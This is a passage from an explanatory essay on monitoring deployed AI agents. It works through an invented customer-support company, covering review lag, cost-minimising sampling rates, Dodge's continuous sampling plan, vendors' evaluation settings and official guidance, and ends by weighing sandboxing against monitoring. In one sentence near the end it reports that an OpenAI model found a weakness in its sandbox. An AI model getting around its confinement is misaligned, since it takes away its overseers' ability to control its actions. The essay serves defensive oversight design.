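- **One repair would leave something else wrong.** If staff recover the welcome credit from a customer who really did want the Basic tariff, they also have to put her back on it.
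- **One action shortens the undo window of another.** If a parcel is due to leave next week, staff have days to correct a wrong address. If the agent then moves the dispatch to this evening, they have only hours.

In the last case, the company should assign a risk tier to the combination, because each change may be low-risk on its own. An automatic rule can hold the dispatch whenever an agent changes both the address and the date in one run, so that a reviewer can check the run before the parcel leaves.

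At the support company, human reviewers should normally check whole runs, since each has only five actions. This may make the estimated error rate less precise, but reviewers can recognise mistakes that they would have to pass if they saw only single actions. For agents that work for hours or days, a program can read the whole run and direct people to the parts where an action depends on something the agent did much earlier.

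## Setting the sampling rate

Monitoring is *adequate* for a kind of action if the company finds and repairs a fault before its harm exceeds a limit stated in advance and before the undo window closes. You can't tell from the sampling rate alone whether monitoring is adequate. For example, reviewing 5% of address changes isn't adequate if nobody opens the sample until the parcels have left.

The limit should reflect how many wrong changes the company can correct. If each one takes three minutes, one employee can correct about 150 in a working day. The support company might therefore set the limit at an average of 150 wrong changes before someone finds the fault.

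### Review lag

Suppose a fault leads the agents to make 100 wrong changes a day, spread evenly over 24 hours. They make 1/(fs) wrong changes on average up to and including the first one that reviewers will catch, where *f* is the sampling rate and *s* the detection rate. But the fault continues while that change waits for review. If it causes *w* wrong changes a day and the review lag is *L* days, the average total by the time a reviewer finds the fault is

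1/(fs) + wL.

A one-day lag adds 100 wrong changes at any sampling rate. With a detection rate of 80%, the totals are:

| Sampling rate | Reviews a day | One-day lag | Four-hour lag | One-hour lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 160 | 256 | 173 | 160 |
| 2.5% | 500 | 150 | 67 | 54 |
| 10% | 2,000 | 113 | 29 | 17 |
| 100% | 20,000 | 101 | 18 | 5 |

The company needs 500 reviews a day to meet its limit of 150 with a one-day lag, but only about 170 with a one-hour lag. An automatic signal can help even more, because a scope rule that catches nine in ten of these mistakes within seconds will usually flag the first one, whatever the sampling rate. The sample is then mainly useful for finding faults that no signal detects.

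Slow faults cause a different problem. If a fault deletes one wrong record a day, a one-day lag adds only one deletion. But at a sampling rate of 2.5%, it takes 50 days on average for the agents to make a deletion that reviewers will catch. If deleted records stay recoverable for 30 days, about 20 of them are gone by then. To repair even the earliest mistake in an average case, the company needs

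1/(fsw) + L + repair time < undo window.

Sampling can't meet this condition for an address change made at 10 a.m. if the parcel leaves at 6 p.m. At a 2.5% sampling rate, the agents take half a day on average to make a wrong change that reviewers will catch, and the review lag adds to the delay. Protecting the first customers affected by a fault requires a check on every change. Sampling limits how long the fault can continue if that check misses it.

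### The cheapest rate

More reviews cost more but find faults sooner, so the company can look for the rate with the lowest total cost. Suppose that reviewing an action costs *r*, the agents take *N* actions a day, new faults begin λ times a day on average, and each wrong change costs *c*. If each fault continues until a reviewer finds it, the average daily cost of reviews and wrong changes is

rNf + λc/(fs).

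The first term rises with the sampling rate and the second falls. The total is lowest where the two effects balance, at rN = λc/(f²s), which gives

f = √[λc/(rNs)].

Suppose a review costs £1, the agents make 20,000 changes a day, a fault begins every 20 days (λ = 0.05), a wrong change costs £20, and reviewers recognise 80% of mistakes. The cheapest sampling rate is then about 0.8%, or 158 reviews a day. At that rate, the company spends £158 a day on reviews and loses an average of £158 a day to wrong changes. These two costs are always equal at the cheapest rate.

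The formula leaves out the review lag because the lag adds the same cost at every sampling rate. If each fault causes 100 wrong changes a day, a one-day lag costs the company another £100 a day on average (0.05 × 100 × £20). Cutting the lag to an hour saves about £96 of that without any extra reviews.

Changing one input at a time gives these results:

| Inputs | Cheapest rate | Reviews a day | Average wrong changes up to and including the first one caught |
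|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.79% | 158 | 158 |
| A wrong change costs £2 | 0.25% | 50 | 500 |
| A wrong change costs £200 | 2.5% | 500 | 50 |
| A fault begins every five days | 1.6% | 316 | 79 |
| Reviewers recognise 40% of mistakes | 1.1% | 224 | 224 |
| The agents make 2,000 changes a day | 2.5% | 50 | 50 |
| The agents make 2 million changes a day | 0.08% | 1,581 | 1,581 |

Rough guesses are good enough for most of these inputs. If the company guesses that a wrong change costs four times as much as it really does, it will sample at twice the rate that minimises its total cost, but that cost will rise by only 25%, from £316 to £395 a day.

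The cheapest rate may still allow more harm than the company accepts. Suppose the company wants an average of no more than 50 wrong changes up to and including the first one caught, before counting the lag. It needs a rate of 1/(50 × 0.8), or 2.5%, which costs £550 a day in total, £234 more than the cheapest rate. The formula would give the same rate if a wrong change cost £200, so a manager who insists on this limit is treating each mistake as ten times as costly as estimated.

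A limit on the average also allows much worse cases. At a 2.5% sampling rate, reviewers miss all of the first 50 wrong changes in 36% of faults. To catch at least one of the first 50 in 95% of faults, the company would have to sample about 7.3% of changes, or 1,450 a day.

The formula leaves out mistakes that have no common cause. If an agent misreads one unusual message, finding that mistake doesn't prevent any others, so the only benefit of the review is the harm it can undo. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule for such cases in its proposal for insuring agents, which is to intervene when the expected loss avoided is at least as large as the extra cost of intervening.

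In the support example, reading a random change with a 1% chance of being wrong avoids an average loss of 16p (0.01 × 0.8 × £20) but costs £1. The review pays for itself only if that chance is above 6.25%. If 17% of flagged changes are wrong, reading one avoids an average loss of £2.72, so the company should read every flagged change. It should justify the random sample by the continuing faults it exposes.

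Xu and colleagues tested controls based on this rule using 1,000 real traces from coding agents. The controls reduced the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%. But they calculated the losses from their own rules and from assumed customer profiles, because there is no history of settled insurance claims for agents yet. Their risk score also multiplies its other factors by how irreversible an action is, so it can understate the harm from thousands of errors that are each easy to reverse.

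If reviewers read whole runs, the company can use the same formula with runs in place of actions. Suppose reading a run costs £2.25 and a faulty run costs £20. The cheapest rate is then 47 of the 4,000 daily runs, or 1.2%.

### Dodge's continuous sampling plan

A fixed rate is wasteful when the agents work well and too low when they don't. Factories faced this problem with goods that came off a production line one after another. In 1943, Harold Dodge of Bell Telephone Laboratories published a plan that changes the rate according to what inspectors find. Shankar and Mohapatra (1994), in *GERT Analysis of Dodge’s CSP-1 Continuous Sampling Plan*, describe its steps:

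1. Inspect every item until *i* items in a row have no defect.
2. Then inspect only a randomly chosen fraction *f* of the items.
3. If one of these has a defect, return at once to inspecting every item, until *i* in a row pass again.
4. Correct or replace every defective item found.

*A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* (1958) calls *i* the *clearing number*. If a share *p* of items is defective and q = 1 − p, a period of full inspection lasts for an average of (1 − qⁱ)/(pqⁱ) items, and a period of sampling for 1/(fp). Combining the two gives the average share of items inspected:

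F = f / [f + (1 − f)qⁱ].

With a clearing number of 50 and a sampling rate of 10%, the plan gives these results:

| Defective items | Average share inspected | Share still defective afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 0.09% |
| 1% | 16% | 0.84% |
| 5% | 59% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 96% | 0.44% |

The share still defective averages at most about 2.2%, because inspectors examine nearly everything when quality is very poor. Different plans can give the same limit. In Shankar and Mohapatra's tables, the share stays at or below 1% with either a clearing number of 108 and a sampling rate of about 10%, or a clearing number of 254 and a rate of about 1%.

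The plan with the 1% rate suits the support company better as long as the agents work well. If 0.1% of changes are wrong, reviewers read about 260 changes a day, compared with 2,200 under the 10% plan. But if 2% are wrong, they read about 12,600 a day, which takes 210 hours. The company couldn't find that many extra reviewers overnight. When full inspection isn't possible, it should pause the type of change that went wrong.

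Dodge's plan depends on several conditions that agents may not meet. A factory can hold an item until it passes inspection, but an agent's change takes effect immediately. By the time a reviewer finds a mistake, the agents have already made many more changes. But a company with complete records can go back and inspect those changes too, and correct any mistakes it can still undo.

The limit in Dodge's plan also assumes *statistical control*, which *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control* (Derman, Johns and Lieberman) defines as every item having the same chance of being defective, whether or not other items are. A faulty prompt breaks this assumption by suddenly raising the error rate. *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan* (Lieberman, 1953) proves that the plan still guarantees a limit without statistical control, but a different one.

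The guarantee can be much weaker in an extreme case. Suppose every item is good during full inspection and defective during sampling. At a sampling rate of 10%, nine defective items get through on average before inspectors pick the tenth, and then 50 good items pass under full inspection. Nine of every 60 items, or 15%, are therefore defective and undetected.

Reviewers who miss faults also weaken the plan, because they return to sampling too soon. If 5% of changes are faulty and reviewers catch only 80% of those, they inspect an average of 46% of changes, compared with 59% if they caught them all. A clearing number of 50 is also too low for rare faults. When a fault affects 1% of changes, there is a 61% chance that it appears in none of 50 consecutive changes. Reviewers with an 80% detection rate have to read 373 changes for a 95% chance of finding such a fault.

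### Rates and triggers by risk tier

The support company can keep Dodge's basic idea of inspecting more after a mistake and less after a long series of correct results. The following table gives starting rates based on the invented figures in this section. The rates apply to whole runs, and a run belongs to the tier of its riskiest action.

| | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|---|
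| Examples | Closing tickets, credits within a daily limit | Changing addresses, tariffs or delivery dates | Sending private data, deleting records permanently |
| Automatic signals | Tool errors, repeated credits, daily totals | Scope rules and state comparison on every run, a model's judgement of consent, counts for each prompt and model version | The same kinds of check, before the action |
| Starting rate | 1% | 2.5% | A decision on every action beforehand |
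| Review deadline | End of the next working day | Four hours, or before the next dispatch or bill if that is sooner | Before the action |
| Raise the rate when | Reviewers find two mistakes in a week | Reviewers find one mistake, or the company changes the model, prompt or tools | Does not apply |
| Stop when | The daily limit runs out, or repairs would take more than a day | A second mistake has the same cause, or repairs may not finish inside the undo window | One wrong action gets through |
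| Who repairs | Support staff on shift | A duty manager pauses the agents, and database staff restore the records | The duty manager, with security or data protection staff |

The medium rate comes from the limit of 50, counted here in runs. The low rate comes from the cost formula for a simpler agent with 4,000 runs a day, where a review costs £1 and a faulty run costs £5. The formula gives 0.9%, which the table rounds up. Every run in the support example includes a tariff change, so all 4,000 are medium risk. Reviewers read 100 of them a day, which takes under four hours at 2.25 minutes each.

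After a mistake, reviewers can raise the sampling rate by checking the same kind of change in other recorded runs until 373 in a row are correct. At a minute per check, this takes about six hours. They should start with the runs whose undo window closes soonest, but they still need a random sample to estimate how common the fault is.

A single mistake is a useful trigger only if mistakes are normally rare. If 0.1% of runs contain an isolated mistake, reviewers who read 100 runs a day and recognise 80% of mistakes find one about every 12 days. If 1% of runs contain one, the reviewers find a mistake on more than half of days, and the sampling rate will almost never return to its starting value. The company then has to respond to an unusual number of mistakes instead of a single one, or improve the agents before relying on this kind of review.

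### Stopping and repair

The fourth premise of the argument for doing without approval is that someone stops the agent and repairs the damage once a check or reviewer finds a mistake. The time this takes adds to the harm in the same way as review lag. Suppose a reviewer discovers the fault at 5 p.m. on Friday, but the only manager who can pause the agents doesn't return until 9 a.m. on Monday. At 100 wrong changes a day, the agents make another 267 in those 64 hours. Whenever the agents are running, someone with the authority to pause them has to be available, or the software has to pause them automatically when a trigger occurs.

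The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's media and digital technology authority (IMDA), recommends matching the response to the risk. Lower-priority alerts can wait for a scheduled review. Higher-priority ones may require pausing the agent until a person assesses the case, and a catastrophic failure may require shutting it down and switching to a fallback.

Pausing every agent may cost more than the fault does. The support company receives about 167 requests an hour. If staff can handle them for an extra £2 each, pausing all the agents costs about £330 an hour, while 100 wrong changes a day at £20 each cost only about £80 an hour. But if the fault affects only customers who share a name with someone else, and ten of them write each hour, pausing the agents for just those requests costs £20 an hour. The company should therefore be able to stop a single tool,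 prompt or type of request.

When the fault is too unclear to isolate, a wider pause may still be right, because the company doesn't know how much harm is occurring. The company may also have to hold parcels that are already due to leave for a wrong address.

The company should then make one person responsible for the repair and set a deadline. That person has to use the records to find every affected customer, undo or compensate for each change, and compare the database with the intended result. If a script makes the corrections, staff should check a few of them before it runs on the rest, because the script could also contain an error. After restarting the agents, the company should sample their runs at the raised rate, as it would for a new version, until enough runs in a row are correct.

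### Vendors' settings and official guidance

Evaluation tools for agents usually let customers choose a sampling rate. In most of these tools, a language model scores the selected runs, so the rates aren't directly comparable with rates for human review.

Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore can evaluate between 0.01% and 100% of sessions, according to AWS's *Create online evaluation*. The default is 10%, but the page gives no reason for that figure, and its code examples use 1% and 80%. AWS's *SamplingConfig* describes the setting as a way to manage the volume and cost of evaluations.

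LangChain, which makes the LangSmith tool, also uses 10% as an example and gives cost control as the reason. LangSmith lets customers target evaluations at runs with negative feedback or a particular tool call, so the support company could evaluate tariff changes more often than ticket closures. But when an evaluator reaches a weekly spending limit, LangSmith pauses it until Monday or until someone raises the limit. If a fault on Wednesday caused many extra runs, the evaluator could reach the limit and stop while the agents continued.

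Langfuse, a similar tool, now gives evaluators the same sample of runs if they have the same filters and sampling rate. Wochinger (2026) explains in *Consistent evaluator sampling* that sharing a sample makes the results comparable, using a 10% rate as the example. At that rate, two evaluators together still cover only 10% of runs, whereas two independent samples would cover 19%. A company should use the same sample to compare evaluators, but may prefer separate samples to find rare mistakes.

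Microsoft (2026) says evaluating every trace is wasteful and evaluating none is risky. Its Foundry platform has a preview feature that picks the traces likely to be most informative. Selecting traces this way can find more mistakes, but a company can't estimate the overall error rate from the selected traces unless it knows each trace's chance of selection.

An example in *AI 에이전트를 지속적으로 평가(미리 보기)(클래식)*, a Korean version of Microsoft's older documentation, sets the sampling rate to 100% with a maximum of 250 evaluations an hour. That limit would cover the support company's average of 167 runs an hour. The company would need the results most during a fault, but if a fault made the agents start 1,000 runs an hour, the tool would evaluate at most a quarter of them.

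Splunk advises customers to evaluate a small sample of traces in production to save money, though they will probably want to evaluate every trace during development. Srikumar and Nguyen criticise basing this decision on cost, and compare companies that let engineering budgets determine what they monitor to a hospital that chooses which patients to monitor by the price of the sensors. The comparison is fair where cost is the only consideration, but a sensible sampling rate depends on both the cost of reviewing and the harm avoided.

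A 10% rate may be reasonable when a model does the judging. If an evaluation costs 1p instead of £1 and the other inputs stay the same, the cost formula gives a cheapest rate of 7.9%. Human reviewers would need 33 hours a day to check 10% of the support company's changes. None of these vendors' pages relates its figure to the number of actions, the harm from a mistake or the undo window.

Official guidance focuses more on harm but does not specify a sampling rate. IMDA's advice on oversight and monitoring includes alert thresholds, audits "at regular intervals" and human review in proportion to risk. IMDA also recommends tracking how often people reject or modify an agent's actions and how quickly they respond, because few rejections and fast responses may be signs of careless approval. It gives priority to monitoring high-risk activities, such as updates to database records. The support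 company would need to distinguish a reversible address change from an update that could endanger someone.

In its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework, the US standards institute NIST similarly expects organisations to monitor AI systems after release and plan for incidents and recovery, but lets them decide how much monitoring they need.

Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* (2025) bases how robust detection should be on three factors: the stakes of an agent's actions, their reversibility, and what the agent's design allows it to do, such as choosing its own tools or remembering past sessions. These factors can help a company rank its agents, but not calculate a sampling rate. The report also lists overwriting data as an example of an irreversible action. That is a sensible default for a company that doesn't keep old values, but too strict for one that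 can restore them within the undo window.

The vendors suggest sampling rates and justify them mainly by cost, while the official guidance and Partnership on AI give reasons based on harm but no rate. A company has to use its own figures to work out how the potential for harm should affect its sampling rate and what that rate would cost.

### The comparison with network packets

Srikumar and Nguyen compare sampling an agent's actions to network security, where engineers may record one data packet in a thousand. The comparison holds only if an event involves many packets or actions.

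A 10-megabyte network transfer takes about 7,000 packets. A sample of one packet in a thousand contains about seven of them on average, and the chance that it contains none is about 0.1%. Each packet carries the addresses of its sender and receiver, so even one can reveal the connection. But if an attack needs only one packet, there is a 99.9% chance that the sample won't include it.

Most mistakes at the support company are more like the single packet. Sampling one in a thousand of its changes gives reviewers 20 a day to check. If a fault causes 100 wrong changes a day and reviewers recognise 80% of the mistakes they check, they take an average of 12 and a half days to catch the first one. By then, the agents have made an average of 1,250 wrong changes, including the one caught, and many parcels have gone to the wrong addresses.

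The comparison works better for companies whose agents take far more actions. With the invented inputs above, sampling one action in a thousand is cheapest for a company whose agents take 1.25 million actions a day. A fault would still cause an average of 1,250 wrong changes up to and including the first one caught, so the company would need automatic checks on every action that could do noticeable harm.

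### Confining agents instead of watching them

Some critics argue that companies should confine agents with sandboxes and limits on their capabilities instead of monitoring them. Confinement has the advantage of working before any harm occurs, and it doesn't depend on a reviewer selecting the right run. If the support software gives an agent access only to the account of the customer who wrote in, the agent can't change the wrong Maria Jensen's address unless the software has identified the wrong customer.

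Srikumar and Nguyen are only partly right when they reply that constraints assume a company can predict how agents will fail, while monitoring is for failures it can't predict. A daily limit on credits caps the loss whatever causes the mistakes, and many monitoring rules catch only the faults that someone anticipated.

Permissions broad enough to be useful also leave room for mistakes. IMDA describes a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong. Before each monthly run, the head of human resources issues an authorisation stating which employee records the agent may use and the most it may pay out in total. Secure hardware blocks anything outside those limits and records every step, including blocked attempts. These limits can prevent a huge overpayment, but a total within the ceiling can still include one salary that is too high and another that is too low.

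Confinement can also fail, as when OpenAI's long-running model found a weakness in its sandbox. A company needs records and checks to notice when an agent has got around its limits.

The company should limit the agents' permissions first, because this reduces how much it has to review. If the limits cut the average cost of a wrong change from £20 to £5, the cheapest sampling rate falls from 0.8% to 0.4%. If they prevent changes to the wrong account, reviewers can spend their time on mistakes that permissions can't stop, such as wrong values and misunderstood requests.
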